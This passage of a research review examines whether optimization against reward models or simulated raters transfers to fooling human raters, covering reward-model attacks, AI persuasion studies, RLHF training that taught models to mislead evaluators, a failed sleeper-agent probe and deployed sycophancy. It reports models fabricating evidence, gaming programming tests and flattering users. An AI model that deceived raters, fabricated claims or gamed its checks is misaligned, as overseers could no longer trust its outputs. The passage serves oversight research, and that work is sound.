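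People were more sensitive to alterations from some networks than from others. When Veerabadran and colleagues altered one copy of an image with each of two kinds of network, people tended to favour the copy from the kind that, like human vision, relies more on shape and less on texture. The two networks were about equally accurate at labelling ordinary photographs, so this accuracy is a poor guide to which model's attacks will work on people.

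The way researchers measure agreement can also make an attack seem to transfer to people when it mostly doesn't. An earlier study found that about 90% of participants agreed with a network's labels for strange synthetic images more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. The earlier study's method would have counted 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network.

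Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the images and gave people four possible labels for each, one of them the network's. When the other three were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three also suited the image, they chose it 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For one image of a glowing orange curve, which the network had labelled a volcano, the choices were volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. People seem to have guessed sensibly from colour and shape, whereas the network was more than 99% confident with a thousand labels available.

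The researchers' choice of images mattered just as much. For the same ten categories, agreement was well above chance with one set of images and below chance with another. A test of raters could go wrong in similar ways. If raters choose between a deceptive answer and an obviously useless one, they will often pick the deceptive one, even if they would have rejected it on its own. If auditors publish only the attacks that worked best, the published success rate will be too high.

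### Flaws that belong to the reward model

Every developer that uses RLHF already has a reward model that stands in for its raters. The reward model is fast and the developer can query it without limit, so several recent audits attack only the reward model and don't test the attacks on people.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three highly ranked reward models with a method called Adv-RM. They trained a small language model to write replies that the target model would score highly and another reward model would score low. For a reply with score R₁ from the target and R₂ from the other model, the reward was

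R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T, and R₁ − C otherwise

T is the target's average score for ordinary replies to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that a reply scoring below T always earns less than one scoring above it. This resembles the approval floor that a reader suggested for the Codenames experiment, with the second reward model in place of a ground truth.

The search quickly found odd weaknesses. Four annotators then compared the attacks with ordinary replies, without knowing which method had produced which attack.

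| Reward model | Example of what it overrated | Attacks that people judged worse |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long reply | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | Text without punctuation | 79% |

Bukharin and colleagues report these percentages as success rates because they wanted replies that the reward model liked and people did not, but someone auditing raters would count the same replies as cases where the attack failed to transfer. Annotators need no training to notice gibberish in the middle of a reply. Even between reward models, the attacks transferred weakly at best, and they did not transfer at all between the two Nemotron models.

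Some attacks on reward models may still work on people, since the method selects against the ones that would. If raters consistently prefer confident wrong answers, both reward models will probably learn that preference and score such answers highly, and the adversary will get little reward for writing them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss bad replies that all the reward models rate highly. Those replies are the most likely to exploit a weakness in the raters.

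The method is still useful for repairing the reward model. Adding about 1,000 attacks to the model's training data, labelled as the worse replies, made it harder to exploit, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. Ordinary training could then run two to three times as long before quality declined. Developers can make this repair without collecting new ratings.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two opposing models, a Hacker and an Auditor, using a frozen reward model. The Hacker earned reward for writing high-scoring replies and for escaping detection by the Auditor. The Auditor used the reward model's internal activity to estimate the probability that a high score was deserved. Then, during ordinary training, the researchers used these estimates to reduce the reward for suspicious replies.

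After ordinary training, the model gave in to a user's disagreement in 72.4% of cases. With the Auditor, it did so in 38.4%, close to the 36.2% before any RLHF. The rate at which it gamed programming tests fell from 61.3% to 19.6%. But the researchers measured these rates with GPT-4, automatic text comparison and software tests, and no human raters judged the results.

The Auditor also learned what a deserved score looks like from replies that people had preferred in the original data, including any they were wrong to prefer. It can therefore catch a model that departs from what raters approved, but it cannot detect that the raters approved the wrong thing. Raters do tend to reward agreement with users, and the Auditor still reduced it, most likely because RLHF had pushed the model to agree far more than the preferred replies did.

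A developer should fix flaws in both the reward model and the raters' judgment, since a policy can exploit either. An auditor has to test an attack on people to learn which kind of flaw it exploits. Suppose an adversary writes 1,000 wrong answers that the reward model scores highly, and raters working under their usual conditions reject 900 of them. Those 900 show that the reward model needs retraining. The other 100 may exploit weaknesses in the raters, but a fresh group should judge them again because some will have been accepted by luck.

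### A test for rating work

None of these studies fitted a model to raters' mistakes, trained a policy to exploit that model, and then measured how many more wrong answers new raters accepted. That experiment would settle the question for the kind of rating work it tested, and it would not be especially expensive.

Questions about long passages would suit this test well, because an answer key is available. The researchers would collect ordinary ratings under a three-minute limit and train a model of the raters on them. The model should predict whether a rater will accept an answer, including when accepting it is a mistake. The researchers would then train an adversarial policy against the model, stop the training, and recruit new raters. These raters would accept or reject one answer at a time, as in the real pipeline, so a badly chosen alternative could not affect the result. Half of the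 answers would be correct.

The comparison groups matter most. All raters would see the same mix of right and wrong answers, but the wrong ones would come from four different sources:

- a model after ordinary training
- a model told to mislead but not trained to do so
- an adversary trained against a stand-in whose ratings the researchers had shuffled
- the adversary trained against the real stand-in

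The model told to mislead shows how much deception comes from instructions alone, without training. The shuffled ratings contain no information about people, so an adversary trained on them shows the effect of optimization alone. Gleave and colleagues' flailing blockers similarly showed the effect of unfamiliar movement alone. The trivia study had neither kind of comparison.

The main result would be a ratio of false positive rates, F, with the ordinary model as the control:

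transfer = [F_people(attack) − F_people(control)] / [F_stand-in(attack) − F_stand-in(control)]

A value of 1 means that people fell for the attack as much as the stand-in predicted. The same calculation gives about 0.76 for the two-square game and about 0.06 for the smallest image changes, where the unfamiliar network replaces the stand-in. The value for written answers could fall anywhere between these, or below zero if the attack makes people wary.

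Detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 30% with 80% probability would take about 290 judgements of wrong answers per group if the judgements were independent. Judgements by the same rater are usually somewhat alike, which might double the number needed. Thirty raters per group, each judging 20 wrong and 20 right answers, would provide 600 judgements of wrong answers. This would take two hours per rater and 240 hours for all four groups, compared with 5,000 hours for 100,000 training judgements.

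Even if the ratio were low, auditors could still use the stand-in to generate thousands of candidates, show several hundred to raters, and retest the ones the raters accepted, but they couldn't report its predictions as a measurement of the raters. They could also refit it to the raters' responses after each round, as Dezfouli and colleagues suggest. If the gap between predicted and actual acceptance narrowed from round to round, the stand-in would be getting better at predicting how people respond to the kinds of inputs the adversary produces.

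The ratio doesn't measure weaknesses that the stand-in lacks. Researchers could check for those by using known weaknesses, such as the tendency of Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers to overlook mistakes in confident wording. They would confirm that the new raters share the weakness, then test whether the adversary finds it without a hint. If the search misses most of the known weaknesses, its failure to find new ones is no reason to trust the raters.

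## How far language optimized for persuasion moves human judgement

The largest experiments on text optimized against people concern political opinions, not ratings. Some of them moved opinions by ten points or more on a 100-point scale in a single conversation, but researchers disagree about how much this matters, with some arguing that chatbots rarely get the chance to do it in everyday use. Researchers also disagree about how the persuasion works. This matters for oversight because text that misleads raters could win approval for wrong answers, while text that persuades them with relevant facts is little threat, since raters should change their minds when they learn something.

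### Choosing the reply that will move people most

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for two to ten turns with a language model that argued for one side, and then rated the statement again. The effect of a conversation is the difference between these final ratings and those of a control group that nobody tried to persuade.

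To optimize the replies, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations to teach it to predict how far a person's belief would move given the conversation so far. They then used best-of-n search in conversations with real people. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

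Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies made two open models more persuasive by 2.32 percentage points on average. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, went from moving opinions by about 6 points to about 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Frontier models gained only 0.63 points on average, and gained nothing in one of the two experiments that included them. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these models' candidate replies vary less, which gives the reward model less to choose between.

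Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain. Searching for replies with the best predicted reactions therefore found something that imitation missed, as supporters of adversarial audits would expect. The search was also mild, because it could only pick from replies the model already tended to write. An adversarial policy would learn to write new ones, which might persuade people more or merely exploit the reward model's mistakes.

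Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so 56,283 of them would take more than 8,000 hours. An auditor might need a similar amount of raters' time to build an equally good model of them.

Personalization added little. The researchers gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and sometimes demographic details. This raised the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and no method added as much as one point. An attack on raters probably doesn't need to be tailored to each of them.

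The paper later appeared in *Science*. Like the preprint, the University of Oxford's announcement, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), gives totals of nearly 77,000 participants and 91,000 conversations.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The most persuasive replies contained many checkable claims. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Some psychological strategies, such as reframing the argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

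Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Replacing the August 2024 GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
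| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to make up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The model told it could make things up was no more persuasive, which suggests the false claims were a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), helps explain why false claims survive. It compared frontier models with several groups of human persuaders.

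| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and earned more if they did well against the AI. When 43 of them came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points.

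The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit changed more than the number of claims, so this result doesn't prove that the claims caused the lead. However, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well across the groups of humans and AIs.

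The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

Optimizing for persuasion could mislead people even if falsehood has no special appeal. When listeners don't check, a false claim persuades them about as well as a true one, so training will reward adding false claims after the true ones have run out.

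The effect extended beyond survey answers to donations. In the last experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for that charity raised it by 7 pence.

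### Models told to manipulate

Language can mislead people without making false claims. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their reasoning. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements while Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer them towards one option.

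The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics with one group. With a second group, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read cards that favoured one option and never talked to the model.

In the policy studies, an AI judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the model changed people's minds about equally often with and without those instructions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt mainly with people who were already refusing to change their minds.

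Manipulation did have an effect in some cases, leading more people to strengthen their view in the investment studies and more to switch sides in the supplement studies. Frequent manipulation is therefore an unreliable sign of success, and an auditor who counts suspicious phrases in a policy's answers would still have to show those answers to raters. The judge also looked for only eight tactics, which did not include subtle calculation errors.

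Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Developers should therefore be cautious about applying audit results from raters in one country to raters in another.

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) describes a small experiment in which people made worse decisions with the most aggressively misleading assistant but also became more suspicious of it.

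### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven frontier models on 19,145 people and found that conversations with the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But participants in such experiments discuss politics because researchers pay them to, and they might never raise the subject with a chatbot on their own.

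Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot for everyday tasks and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them afterwards had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

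The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and this effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to raise the subject. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. Lack of exposure does not fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even for people who received at least one covert argument because of the instruction. Participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were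 no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the chatbot argued openly.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, but their argument is much less reassuring about oversight. A chatbot can influence a user's view of the economy only if the user brings it up, whereas a rater reads whatever the policy writes about the question being judged. The researchers also changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, so their results don't set an upper bound on how persuasive an optimized policy could be.

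The researchers took opening messages from the covert conversations, generated openly persuasive replies to them, and scored both kinds of reply with a public reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. If human raters share this preference, training on their ratings would discourage open persuasion more than covert persuasion. However, people partly noticed the covert persuasion. They rated that chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

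### A persuader trained on simulated jurors

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, went further than selecting replies and trained models to persuade by reinforcement learning. They used records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror, who gave a probability of conviction after each of the prosecutor's three messages. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

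r = μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start and μ₃ is the juror's belief after the third message. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so another model could check the prosecutor's claims against it and count any that the prosecutor had made up.

When the juror began with a belief of 0.1, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. The largest possible shift was 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutors also fabricated more when selling a house and giving nutrition advice, although they had not trained on either task.

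Honest methods could also work, since logical arguments were among the tactics associated with larger shifts in judgement, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrications. Giving the prosecutor a list of forbidden tactics slightly reduced their use before training, but their use rose again as training continued. Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden tactic cut their number by more than half, but with this penalty the prosecutors' persuasiveness improved by only about 27%.

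Training also made the prosecutors worse at recognizing fabricated claims when asked about them directly. Some of the fabrication may therefore have been confusion rather than deceit, and an auditor could not rely on such a model to identify its own false claims.

No person took part, so the experiment provides evidence about what this reward does to a persuader, but not about how many people would believe the persuader. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, which compared people's beliefs after every message in a debate with an AI with those of simulated listeners. An AI judge scored ordinary language models playing the listener at about 65 out of 100 for human likeness, and real people at 80. These models also moved towards a deliberately naive persuader, while a simulator with an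 explicit model of beliefs moved away.

The people fell into two groups of similar size, one that barely moved and one that moved by an average of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second group moved mostly early on and then drifted back a little. The simulated jurors' average shift of 0.86 is about twice as large, although the topics were very different. If raters are divided in the same way, the average effect could be modest even when the effect on about half of them is large.

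### From opinions to ratings

Changing a political opinion is different from accepting a wrong answer. A person who hears accurate facts about a policy and moves from 40 to 50 has not made a mistake, and the political experiments had no answer key to show whether anyone did. Developers also pay raters to check answers, whereas participants in these studies mostly had no reason to look anything up, and DeepMind's participants could not leave the browser window. A careful rater might reject an answer because of a false claim that a listener would let pass, so text that persuades listeners could do worse than plain text with raters.

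DeepMind's investment studies came closest to giving people a reason to be careful. Participants could stake a small bonus on the plan they had chosen, and more of them did so after talking to the model than after reading the cards. Having money at stake did not make them immune to persuasion, but the funds were fictitious, so they had nothing outside the conversation to check.

A rater with three minutes to check an answer has about five seconds per claim if it contains 37 claims, compared with 15 seconds if it contains 12. The large number of claims that seems to make AI persuasive would also make its answers harder to check. Limiting length might help with both problems, much as a cap on critiques stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge in DeepMind's debate experiment, but some questions need long answers.

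Raters usually read a finished answer instead of holding a conversation, which removes some of the AI's advantage but not most of it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also showed some participants a fixed 200-word message. Their figures imply that it moved opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders, and when they contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters a great deal in politics, but it doesn't protect ratings, because developers record them within minutes and may use them in training long after the raters have had second thoughts.

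Even a small shift in judgement can matter for training. In the basic-income experiment, the open conversation moved the average opinion by about an eighth of the scale but changed support for the payment by 21 percentage points, presumably because many people were close to the dividing line. Raters who must accept or reject an answer also have a dividing line, so a small shift in their opinions could likewise change many of their decisions. Training can then amplify any resulting advantage, as RLHF did with raters' slight preference for longer answers.

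A developer could warn raters that some answers may be trying to mislead them. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a similar warning on 2,144 Americans, who each discussed one of their own economic misconceptions with ChatGPT. The conversations were less persuasive when people had first read that the chatbot was politically biased. But ChatGPT was disputing a mistaken belief, so the warning made people harder to correct. A warning to raters could likewise lower their false positive rate just by making them distrust every answer. To detect this, an auditor would also need to count the correct answers that raters reject.

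## Whether ordinary training finds the same errors

Ordinary training doesn't reward a policy for being wrong, so the policy learns to mislead raters only when that wins approval more easily than doing the work well. An adversarial policy earns extra reward for bad work, so it might learn tricks that ordinary training would never produce and miss others that it would easily produce. The developer wastes some effort if it fixes tricks that no normal run would use, but if the audit misses the tricks that a normal run does use, the developer will keep trusting raters whom its next model will fool.

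Supporters of the audit can reply that both policies face the same raters, so a weakness that helps one should usually help the other. The Codenames experiment fits this view, since ordinary and adversarial training exploited the same flaws. But each careless overseer in that experiment had only one flaw, so neither kind of training could have found a different one. Human raters have an unknown number of weaknesses, and the two kinds of training could easily find different ones.

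Wen and colleagues distinguish intended sophistry, where researchers use prompts, examples or a rigged reward to make a model mislead people, from unintended sophistry, which emerges from normal training not designed to produce it. Most earlier experiments studied the intended kind and assumed that the results would also apply to the unintended kind. Wen and colleagues looked for unintended sophistry and measured it with human evaluators.

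### A normal training run, judged by people

The models did two tasks. In the reading task, a model saw a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, along with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. It chose an answer and argued for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

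For the reading task, the researchers tried rewards from two reward models. One, which they call task-specific, was trained on people's verdicts on this kind of answer and argument. The other was a general model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule's verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another. True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

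The evaluators were more careful than typical raters. For reading, the researchers hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a trial that removed those who did badly, especially anyone who simply agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students. Readers had three minutes per answer with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. When they gave a verdict with full confidence, they earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

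The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

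Correctness barely changed. For reading with the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment. Evaluators judging the policy trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance, partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection.

The false positive rates are the most informative numbers because they cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The reading task had two options, so the model chose the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. The 24.1-point increase therefore cannot have come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

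The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one, and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators did not cause the result either. People also tried at least as hard when judging the trained model. Readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

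### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the reading model often made obvious mistakes, such as inventing irrelevant evidence or starting out defending one answer and ending up defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but that evidence supported its answer. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to help its case, and its reasoning had fewer obvious gaps.

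The programs changed in a similar way. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, even when they failed more of the full test set than the earlier programs did. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set and the one written after passed 26.8%, but the evaluator accepted only the later one. The later programs also contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators looked for first, and they were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests.

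Deliberate training likewise removed the most obvious mistakes from the work of Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky solver. The resemblance is encouraging for an audit but loose, because the tasks and models were different and nobody measured how much the two sets of errors overlapped.

### A detector that failed, and a control run

One of Wen and colleagues' tests counts against the assumption that intended and unintended sophistry are alike. Anthropic researchers had built a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity, to detect a "sleeper agent", which many of them had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They measured how the model's activity differed between outputs affirming that it was a helpful AI and outputs denying it, and the probe checked for the same difference while the model worked. Given one flawed program and one sound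 one, the probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues improved the probe, but on their own trained model it did little better than guessing.

A plausible explanation is that a sleeper agent has two modes, one for prompts with the trigger and one for the rest, and the probe only has to detect which mode is active. Ordinary training doesn't create separate modes. The same learned behavior produces both correct and incorrect programs, and the model may not represent internally which are which.

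An adversarial policy would fall somewhere between these cases. Like an ordinary policy, it learns from raters' approval and needs no trigger. But it gets more reward for approved answers that are wrong, so it benefits from identifying which answers are wrong, and a probe might detect that. A detector trained on the adversarial policy could therefore work well on that policy but miss the same kind of error in the deployed model. Wen and colleagues tested only one type of probe, so other detectors might do better.

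They also ran a control in which they rewarded the model for being correct instead of for looking correct. Correctness rose on both tasks, so their training method could teach the model something useful. The false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards, and in programming, people became better at judging how confident to be. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than training itself, caused most of the harm.

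The control is less convincing for the reading task. The reward depended only on which answer the model chose, not on the quality of its argument, and its arguments were generally poor. Evaluators often marked themselves unsure, which counted as a rejection, so bad writing rather than honesty explains part of the low false positive rate. A fairer control would have rewarded correct answers supported by sound arguments.

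### Whether the run was normal

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading experiment was not a normal training run. They had planned to build on it, but their reruns produced models that gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They examined the code and found two problems.

The reward models scored each argument using the question, the two answers and the argument itself, but not the passage, so they could reward a plausible quotation whether or not it was real. The code also cut the passage that the policy saw to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the shortened training passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. A policy cannot learn to be right from such passages, so it can earn more reward only by becoming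 more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering and improved the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as reward rose. The original result therefore seems fragile, although this test does not show whether the newer model or the new instructions made the difference.

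A forum version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and that shortened inputs are common in training software. They maintain that the deception was unintended because they never rewarded the model for misleading people, but they concede that "intentionality is a spectrum". Chandna and colleagues object that the paper did not mention withholding the passage or shortening the inputs. The reply cites earlier debate experiments as precedents, but judges in those experiments who could not read the passage had other help, such as verified quotations.

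The critics are probably right that this was not standard practice, and the reading result should not be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The human data are still useful evidence on whether attacks transfer to people, because evaluators who had the passage accepted far more wrong answers from a policy trained against a reward model that did not have it.

The flaws also made the experiment close to an accidental audit. Because the policy mostly could not determine the correct answers, it could do little except become more convincing. Models still face this situation whenever training includes tasks that are too hard for them. It no longer applies to these questions, since GPT-4o answered at least 92% of them correctly when given the full passage. The original study used seven-billion-parameter models that are now several years old.

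Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) offer some support for this reading in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole in the automatic grading. On hard problems, where the model could initially solve 20%, it learned to exploit the loophole in every unsupervised run. On easier problems, where it could initially solve 49%, it did so in only 60% of runs. The study used no human raters, but the result suggests that ordinary training finds exploits more often when the model can rarely solve the problems honestly.

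Nobody has repeated the human study with the corrected setup. Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the reward rose while accuracy fell, and theirs did not meet that definition. But their policy still got 28% of answers wrong, and raters might accept a larger share of its wrong answers than before training, because the false positive rate can rise even when accuracy improves.

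The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. However, the training reward was a rule based on two tests, so the result concerns a model of human checking, not a reward learned from human ratings.

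### Cases from deployed systems

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can lead a model to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products. They distinguish between feedback from users, who rate answers for their own reasons, and feedback from annotators, whom developers pay to judge quality. The best-documented case involves feedback from users.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery,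 and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

So human ratings were part of the cause, but OpenAI did not isolate their effect from that of the other changes. The weakness of human ratings also affected the check before release. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and released it because of these positive signals even though some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

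An adversarial audit might well have found this problem, but only if the auditors had counted flattery as bad work. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery at the time. Researchers had already measured raters' preference for agreement in 2023, so a developer could have suspected the problem without training an adversary. But nobody had measured how much this mixture of rewards would amplify it.

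A small reward for agreement may be enough to teach a model to agree with people who are wrong. In another of Wong and colleagues' experiments, a model answered medical questions from patients who suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model received 1 point for matching a doctor's answer and only 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong, yet training made it agree with more of the wrong suggestions. The researchers wrote this reward themselves to imitate a judge biased towards agreement, so human ratings did not cause the change.

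Public rankings give developers another reason to please raters. Wen and colleagues note that companies use Chatbot Arena scores to evaluate, train and advertise their models, even though the votes come from anonymous, untrained users who may spend only a minute on each. Their run with the general reward is a small example of training on those votes. It raised approval without improving the answers, and it had all the problems that Chandna and colleagues found.

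An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in LMArena's ranking when LMArena adjusted for emotional tone and emojis, which suggests that its style had helped it win votes. The drop alone does not show whether its developer had trained it on people's votes, picked it from several candidates or just instructed it to be chatty.

Picking from candidates could have a large effect without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats selection as a form of optimization that can exploit a scorer's mistakes just as training can. Suppose a developer enters 20 versions of equal quality, and differences in style spread their ratings with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated version will typically score about 19 points above the average, and that gain would come entirely from selection by human votes.

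Wahi also describes a production system in which software revised a model's instructions to raise its score from an AI judge. Although nobody had asked the software to trick the judge, one revision raised the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rated highly. The model became no more precise at identifying defects. The judge was another model, so this is not evidence about people.

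OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The cause was a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers that mentioned these creatures higher than similar answers that didn't. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the habit then spread beyond the personality, and that OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered its training data. It is unclear whether human ratings had shaped the faulty reward.

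An adversarial audit would probably have missed the goblin metaphors. It rewards a policy for wrong answers that raters approve, and a goblin metaphor isn't wrong, so the policy has no particular incentive to use one. Ordinary training found this error because it was easy to exploit and often compatible with good work. Favoring length or formatting is a similar error, and studies of rater bias seem better suited to finding errors of this kind.

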